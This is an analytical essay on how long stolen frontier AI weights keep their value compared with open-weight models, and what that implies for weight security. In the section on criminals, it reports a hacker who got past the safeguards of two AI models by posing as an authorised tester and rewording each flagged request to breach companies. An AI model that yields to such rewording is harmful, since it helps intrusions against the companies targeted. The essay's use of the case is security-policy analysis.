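The lag depends on very few releases. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. If Moonshot had kept its weights private, the best open-weight model would have been Ergo, 177 days behind. Amazon's entry limits how much any one Chinese decision can lengthen the lag, but a single developer that stopped releasing its weights could still add almost three months to a payoff window.

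Lambert doesn't think governments can prevent open-weight models from appearing. Training a strong model that isn't quite at the frontier costs little compared with running models for millions of customers, so if one country bans such models, someone elsewhere will release them. This is a good reason to expect open-weight models to catch up eventually, but how long a stolen model keeps its value depends partly on how soon they do.

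### China's draft export controls

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so Chinese law could affect the lag more than any American rule. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), published on 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, exporters of the listed technologies must register before transferring or licensing them abroad.

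China's draft export rules could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters (essentially weights), or with certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). GLM-5.3, with about 750 billion parameters, is well below the threshold.

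China's rules would treat open-weight releases leniently. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. For new open-source releases, the ministry promised automatic licences, which Xinhua, the state news agency, said would allow export almost as soon as a company files. The rules would not cover serving a restricted model to foreigners through an API or app.

The interim registration doesn't seem to have delayed anyone much. MiniMax announced on 23 October that it had completed the process for publishing several recent and forthcoming models, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that DeepSeek had also obtained clearance. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the rules began and still released the weights on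 the promised date.

The greater risk to open-weight releases is that Beijing would have a licensing system it could tighten later. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in July officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. A stricter rule would most likely target cyber capability. The draft would ban exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software flaws. If officials decided that either rule covered a general-purpose model good at hacking, open-weight models could fall further behind in cyber capability while their lag in ordinary programming stayed the same.

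### Two forecasts and the record

In February 2026, Lambert thought the lag was steady at about six months and would most likely stay between six and nine. That is longer than the public indices show, including Epoch AI's average of four months, but closer to CAISI's eight months and the six to seven months that Epoch AI found in cyber. Lambert had warned that the public indices might not represent the true frontier, so the mismatch counts only partly against him.

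By the middle of the year, he expected American closed labs to draw clearly ahead. The public indices hadn't shown this by December, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at release than Kimi K3 had been. The closed models' large leads on Amazon's private tasks are consistent with his view, but one set of results can't establish that the gap is growing. Some of the effects he expected, such as those of funding difficulties, couldn't show up in new models before 2027.

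Ho predicted in April that the gap between American and Chinese AI was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. He also thought that developers with a tenth of the computing power probably couldn't compete at the frontier. So far he has been right about the frontier. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American. But less than a year has passed, and individual Chinese releases have come closer than his argument about training time implies.

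Separating the gap in time from the gap in ability makes the two forecasts easier to reconcile. Before reasoning models, the best score on Epoch's index was rising by 6 points a year, so a four-month lag was a gap of 2 points. At the current 14 points a year, the same lag is a gap of nearly 5 points. Closed laboratories can therefore draw ahead in ability while the lag stays at four months. A thief would have no more time than before until open-weight models caught up, but the stolen model would be further ahead of them in the meantime. If it lost value at a steady rate and each point of advantage were worth the same, the theft would be worth about 2.3 times as much as before.

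The record gives no strong reason to expect the lag to vanish or double. For a theft in late 2026, six to eight months remains a reasonable general forecast, with a shorter lag for routine programming. If that forecast is badly wrong, the actual lag is more likely to be longer than shorter. It can shrink by at most six to eight months, but a sudden advance by closed laboratories, a ban on publishing cyber-capable weights, or a few developers closing their models could lengthen it by more than that.

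### How a theft would shorten the lag

All these forecasts assume that the theft doesn't affect how fast others catch up. If the thief publishes the weights, others catch up to that model the same day, and anyone else who had stolen it loses their advantage too.

A thief that develops its own models could instead use the stolen one as a teacher. Ho notes that distillation originally meant training a student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A customer usually sees only the tokens the model outputs, while someone with the weights can record all the probabilities and any reasoning the developer normally hides. The developer also can't close the thief's account or limit its requests.

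Producing the data wouldn't take long. In the earlier hypothetical example, 12 rented chips produced 2,500 tokens a second. They would need about 19 days to generate the 4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to distil R1. With 120 such chips, it would take about 46 days to generate the 100 billion tokens MiniMax may have collected.

Suppose a developer steals a model three months before its release, and open-weight models would normally match it six months after release. The developer needs two months to set the model up, one to produce the data and two to train a student, and then publishes the student's weights. If the student is as good as the stolen model, an open-weight equivalent appears five months after the theft instead of nine. Once the stolen model is set up, the developer has three months to use it before that equivalent appears, instead of seven. A slightly worse student would end the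 developer's advantage for some jobs but not for harder ones.

A thief who wants an exclusive advantage would therefore keep the student private. A company whose business depends on publishing strong models might release it anyway, because it gains by offering a better model than rival open-weight developers. Outsiders would see only an unusually fast release, so the measured lags could already reflect an undiscovered theft.

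If closed developers stop outsiders from distilling their models (training other models on their answers), open-weight models will probably take longer to catch up, and a would-be thief will have one fewer alternative to stealing. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a restriction that was later lifted. While in force, such a rule makes the models harder to distil and their weights more valuable to steal.

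## How long theft pays for different thieves and uses

The general lag in 2026 was probably between four and eight months. Epoch AI's public index gave the lower figure in May, and CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the higher one. The table below puts both into the formula for the payoff window, W = L + h − d, assuming a start-up delay of two months. Nobody has measured how long a thief would need to get a stolen frontier model working, so the last column gives the delay that would reduce each window to zero.

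| Lag (months) | Time of theft | Calculation | Payoff window | Delay that would close the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Three months before release | 4 + 3 − 2 | 5 months | 7 months |
| 4 | At release | 4 + 0 − 2 | 2 months | 4 months |
| 4 | Three months after release | 4 − 3 − 2 | None | 1 month |
| 8 | Three months before release | 8 + 3 − 2 | 9 months | 11 months |
| 8 | At release | 8 + 0 − 2 | 6 months | 8 months |
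| 8 | Three months after release | 8 − 3 − 2 | 3 months | 5 months |

In the one case with no window, the thief would do better to wait a month and download an equally good model.

Stealing the model three months earlier always gives the thief three extra months, but those months matter more when the lag is short. If the model loses value steadily, a theft three months before release is worth about six times as much as a theft on release day when the lag is four months, and a little over twice as much when it is eight.

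These windows apply only to work that needs everything the stolen model can do. Many jobs need much less, and when an open-weight model is already good enough for a job, stealing a better one gives no advantage, however far open models lag behind the frontier. For example, one commenter on *How far behind are open models* had paid access to Claude Opus 4.6 but still sometimes chose a small open-weight Qwen model for programming, partly because it forced them to keep understanding the code.

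### Resellers and criminals

A reseller's customers can buy the same model from its developer once it is released, so the reseller's window is only h − d. A theft three months before release leaves one month, which is very little time to find customers, and a later theft leaves none.

Selling access could also expose the theft. Banerjee points out that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious service. A reseller could avoid competing with the developer by serving people the developer turns away, such as banned users. But those customers can use open-weight models, which hosting companies offer for little more than the cost of the chips.

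Instead of stealing a model, a criminal group can use an open-weight one or lie to a closed one. Uren describes a hacker of modest skill who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies while claiming to be running authorised security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time the hacker reworded the request and carried on. Uren thinks the same person could now get similar results from Qwen 3.6 on their own machine. A group therefore has no reason to steal a model for this kind of hacking.

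Harder attacks are a better reason to steal a model, but even these are getting cheap. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 per release. The model built them from security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), a set of predictions about AI security, puts the budget of a major criminal syndicate's operation at up to $1 million, enough for about a thousand such attacks. Stealing a closed model would make sense only for targets that GLM-5.3 can't handle.

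Criminals may also have trouble running what they steal. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A group without a data centre might therefore get more use from a free model that is a year behind than from a stolen one that needs dozens of specialised chips.

### States with and without a strong laboratory

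A state with a near-frontier laboratory already has a good alternative to a stolen model, and it may be better than anything the public can download. Clark writes in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter on AI research, that Kimi K3 typically matched or trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the tests reported by its developer, Moonshot. Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned the model to the benchmarks, so the true gap was probably larger. If the state can use its laboratory's models two months before their weights are released, its window is two months shorter than the ones in the table.

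Such a state could still plausibly steal a model despite the shorter window, because it can do more with each month. Its engineers have run models of this size, and it can use the stolen model to train its own or speed up its research.

A state without a strong laboratory would otherwise have to rely on the best open-weight model, so its window starts from the full lag between that model and the stolen one. It would probably take longer to put the stolen model to use, though. If it needs four months instead of two, its window is two months shorter.

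This kind of state may lack the means to apply the stolen research methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied, so weights suit it better. Russia has this problem in *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. Its spies regularly steal research secrets from American companies, but the secrets do Russia little good because it has no major AI project. Russia also tries to steal a model and fails.

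Banerjee assumes that only countries in the AI race would buy stolen weights. This assumption may therefore leave out some of the keenest buyers, as long as they have the chips to run the model.

| Thief | Next-best alternative | Three months before release | At release | Three months after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller with ordinary customers | The developer's own service | 1 month | None | None |
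| Criminal group, ordinary hacking | An open-weight model, or a closed one it can deceive | None | None | None |
| Criminal group, hardest attacks | The best open-weight model | 5–9 months | 2–6 months | 0–3 months |
| State with a near-frontier laboratory | Its own model, two months ahead of public weights | 3–7 months | 0–4 months | 0–1 month |
| State without one | The best open-weight model, with a four-month start-up delay | 3–7 months | 0–4 months | 0–1 month |

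The ranges cover lags of four to eight months. The two states have the same windows only because the table subtracts an assumed two months from each, from one because it has a better alternative and from the other because it starts more slowly.

### Models that nobody can buy

The table assumes that the developer eventually releases the model. A model that stays private, or that only selected partners can use, may give a thief a longer lead. A reseller would then have something unique to sell until another developer offered an equally good model.

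It is less clear that secrecy keeps open-weight models from catching up as quickly. Their developers keep improving them while the closed model is unreleased. Secrecy slows that work only if developers need to study the closed model or train on its answers.

The time a thief has before another model catches up can vary widely. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and DeepSeek-V2 caught up about 14 months after the release. A thief who took GPT-4 as soon as it was trained and needed two months to set it up would have had about 19 months to use it before then. Cloutier and colleagues supposed that Anthropic finished training Mythos Preview in mid-February 2026. If so, GLM-5.3 came close to it at building exploits about six and a half months later, and a thief with the same two-month delay would have had about four and a half months.

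Restricting access to Mythos Preview therefore produced a much shorter window than the old 19 months, at least for building exploits. The advantage lasted longer for long attacks than for exploit building. One restricted model is also too little evidence to rule out a much longer lead next time, especially if a developer keeps both the model and the method behind it secret.

Longer safety checks could give thieves more time to use a stolen model before its release. Clark reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed that companies share models with a testing body up to 30 days before release. If that delayed a release by a month, someone who had already stolen the model would have an extra month before customers could use it, but open-weight models might not take any longer to catch up.

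### Research gains that outlast the model

A stolen model that speeds up AI research could be valuable long after it is out of date, because the thief keeps the model's discoveries. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes research five times faster, and thinks it could help a lagging country overtake its rivals. Without such a speed-up, he thinks stealing a model early may be worth less.

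*AI 2027* expresses such a speed-up as a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on AI methods in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Methods account for about half of overall progress and growth in computing power for the rest, so a tenfold multiplier makes overall progress only about five times faster.

A thief who used Banerjee's model for five months would do 25 months of research. If the best free model has a multiplier of 1.5, the thief could have done 7.5 months of research with that instead, so the theft adds 17.5 months. A thief with only enough chips to work at half speed would gain about nine months. Since methods are half of progress, those nine months amount to about four and a half months of overall progress.

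The gain is much smaller if the stolen model is only slightly better than the free one. With a multiplier of 1.7 for the stolen model and 1.5 for the free one, five months of use would add one month of research at full speed. Open-weight models can already do some of this work. Clark notes that, according to Moonshot, Kimi K3 wrote a compiler (a program that translates code for AI chips) and designed a small chip in a single 48-hour run.

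Adding more AI workers also speeds up research only to a point. In *AI 2027*, the leading company runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which do as much programming as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. The company's progress on methods becomes only four times faster, because other things besides programming hold research back. A thief with far fewer chips would have less programming help and could run fewer experiments.

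In the scenario, China steals an earlier model, Agent-2, which triples the pace of research. China is about six months behind when it starts planning the theft, which it carries out in February 2027. By August, it is two months behind, but its laboratory is working at half the American company's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. Its spies have also lost their access, so it must train its own models from then on.

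China is two months behind, but the American company's research multiplier rises from 10 in June to 25 by August, so in two months the company does between about 20 and 50 months of ordinary research on methods. China may therefore face a larger gap in ability than before, even though it has reduced the gap in time.

In the story, the stolen model itself also gives a fairly brief advantage. By July, other American companies are releasing models that approach what the leading company had in January, so paying customers are getting abilities close to Agent-2's about five months after the theft.

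The writers chose the multipliers, so none of this is evidence of what would happen in a real theft. In July 2025, they also pushed back their forecast for some of these advances by a year and a half. But the scenario shows why a short window doesn't always mean a small reward, since the discoveries stay useful until rivals make them too. A state with a strong laboratory and plenty of chips could gain a lot this way, while a reseller or criminal group would gain almost nothing.

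### Harm that cannot be undone

How long a stolen model stays useful is a poor measure of the danger when one successful attack can do permanent damage. A thief who uses the model to destroy a hospital's records in the second month of a five-month window does as much harm as if the window had lasted for years.

The window still helps show how much of the danger comes from the theft. After it closes, anyone can download a model with the same ability, and AISI warns that the risk from such a release is also permanent. The theft gives one attacker a few months' head start. That matters most when defenders would have used those months to protect themselves, for example by repairing software. If they would have done nothing, the theft makes the danger arrive sooner but doesn't change what eventually happens.

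The free alternatives offer little protection in the meantime. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The model refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given.

Even a few months' access to a stolen model could be enough for a biological attack. *AI 2027* describes a model so helpful to amateur weapon designers that the government sees a significant chance of terrorists destroying civilisation if they get the weights. If such a model existed, its developer would have to protect it as well as possible from the day it was trained, even if the weights were expected to lose most of their commercial value within months.

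### Stealing again

A thief who can return for each new model can keep a constant advantage by getting a new copy as each window closes. If each theft happens on release day, with a two-month delay and a four-month lag, the thief needs a new copy every two months. With an eight-month lag, one every six months is enough. OpenAI and Anthropic have been releasing flagships about every two months, so there would usually be something new to steal.

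Whether a thief can steal again depends on how much harder the first theft makes the next one. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders think they may get only one chance, because the American company will notice the theft and improve its security. They have to choose between stealing Agent-1 immediately and waiting for a better model.

Waiting to steal a better model can be sensible. In the scenario, Agent-1 would make China's research up to 50 per cent faster, while Agent-2 makes research three times as fast, so Agent-2 adds four times as much extra research each month. If both models would stay useful for the same length of time and nothing is lost by waiting, waiting is the better choice as long as the chance of success stays above a quarter of what it is now. A thief with only one chance would therefore tend to save it for a model that is much better than the free alternatives.

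Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if attackers had many chances. Dean's forecast gives this some support. It assumes that the American government discovers the theft within a month, but that a company with good protection against criminals still needs about 12 months to become secure against the most capable states. That is longer than any window in the first table, so a state could use up its first copy and try again before the new defences were finished. In a small real example, intruders broke into Fireworks AI twice, less than three weeks apart, the second time soon after the company had found a problem.

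Continuous access is worth far more than one stolen model, but a thief can't count on it. Each theft risks discovery, and one failure could end that access.

### When protection matters most

Weights need the best protection between the end of training and the first few months after release. A thief who steals them before release gets both the head start and the full lag. Many of the places where weights are vulnerable already exist before release. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list five settings from RAND's earlier work, and three of them (training, research and internal use) can come before any customer has access.

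Strong security is difficult to add after a developer discovers that a model is dangerous. If the highest level of security takes a year to build, as Dean estimates, most of the payoff window will have passed before it is ready. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly recommend that developers protect research methods by starting early on secure buildings, staff checks and supplier checks, because these take a long time to arrange. The developer therefore has to build its security for models it hasn't trained yet.

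Stealing a model also takes time. Dean's descriptions of attackers allow several months for a criminal syndicate's operation, a year for an ordinary state operation and several years for a top-priority one. An attacker who starts planning when a model comes out may therefore get it too late for the theft to pay. In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence infiltrates the American company years before it steals Agent-2. Developers should therefore worry about intruders who already have access but have not yet stolen anything.

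### What a delay achieves

Defenders can make a theft much less valuable just by delaying it, and Dean's security levels reflect this. A company reaches a given level for weight security if it has a 95 per cent chance of defeating a certain kind of attacker who tries to steal a frontier model in less than two months.

If the lag is four months, a two-month delay would eliminate the window for a thief who had planned to steal the model on release day. If the lag is eight months, the delay would shrink the window from six months to four, and the theft would keep between 44 and 67 per cent of its value, as in the earlier worked case. The result is the same whether the delay comes before the break-in or while the thief is trying to get the model running.

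Delay reduces the value of a theft less when the theft is early. If an attacker plans to steal a model three months before release but succeeds one month before, a four-month lag still leaves three months of use. The thief keeps 60 per cent of the original value under sudden loss and 36 per cent under steady loss.

It also does little to prevent a catastrophe that needs only one day of access. A developer shouldn't treat two months of resistance as enough for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, unless others can use that time to make the attack harder.

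### When developers could relax protection

The clearest case for relaxing protection is a model that the developer has published. RAND argued in its 2024 report that securing particular copies no longer has any value once anyone can download the model. It also excluded from the report models whose weights aren't critical to protect, and suggested that security could depend on how dangerous each model is.

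By the same reasoning, a developer might relax protection of a closed model once a more capable open-weight model is available. Judging by past lags, such a model would often appear within a year of the closed model's release.

That decision requires comparing the models on every dangerous task, not just on an overall score. In late August 2026, for example, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but Mythos Preview was still worth stealing for long attacks. The free model should be at least as good at each task, with enough margin to allow for errors in the tests.

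Old weights can also help a thief get newer ones. If a closed developer builds new models on an old base, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, someone who steals the old base model already has the most expensive part of its successor. Weights can also reveal research methods, which may stay valuable after the model is no longer competitive. A developer would have to check for both before deciding that a model no longer matters.

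Relaxing protection for a retired model may bring little benefit. RAND notes that models are hard to isolate because customers need constant online access to them. Once customers stop using a model, its developer can move the remaining copies offline. Whether to relax protection matters more for older models that people still use, since strict security can make them more expensive and less convenient to run.

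Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy by the research organisation GovAI, explains the change behind the appendix. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place in time. It now argues that some of its commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. GovAI includes one of RAND's security levels among the measures affected.

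This approach, like letting protection expire when a free model catches up, is based on how much danger a model adds to what is already available. The two differ because a competitor with poor security may still have a closed model that nobody has stolen.

The policy also separates the danger a model adds from its total danger. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's regular risk reports should disclose when a model is dangerous, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. He also writes that Anthropic's existing stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, should continue to apply across its models, and that its security must also protect against insiders. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach RAND's fourth security level, which is meant to stop ordinary operations by state-backed groups.

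Continuing to protect every model is simpler than deciding when each one has become harmless, and it avoids relaxing security too early, but it takes staff time to guard weights that a thief would no longer want. As models age, some of that effort might do more good protecting research methods.

### The lag as time to prepare

AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers get similar models without safeguards. It estimates that they have four to seven months for cyber capability. AISI points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to improve basic security and use AI for defence.

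A theft shortens this period. Suppose defenders get access on release day. If a thief steals the model that day and needs two months to set it up, defenders have two months to prepare. If the thief steals it three months earlier, the attacks can start a month before most defenders have the model.

Anthropic's partners had 143 days with Mythos Preview between its announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. If a thief had stolen the model on the day of the announcement and taken two months to set it up, the partners would have had about 60 days. With the same setup time, a theft in mid-February would have left the partners about a week.

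Uren argued in June 2026 that open-weight models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and thought governments should prepare for anyone being able to run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Better security across government and business would then matter more than export bans or stronger safeguards on closed models.

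He was right that restrictions wouldn't keep this kind of ability scarce for long. His example of the hacker who got past the safeguards also shows that many criminals don't need unrestricted weights. But his argument was about two months premature for building exploits, and even more premature for long attacks.

Restrictions and strong weight security can therefore give defenders some time, but this helps only if they use it to fix their systems. An organisation that takes six months to install a security update will gain little from a four-month lag. Epoch's Firefox tests show that even a much shorter delay in installing one can be dangerous. Shipping fixes faster would protect people from both thieves and anyone using a free model.
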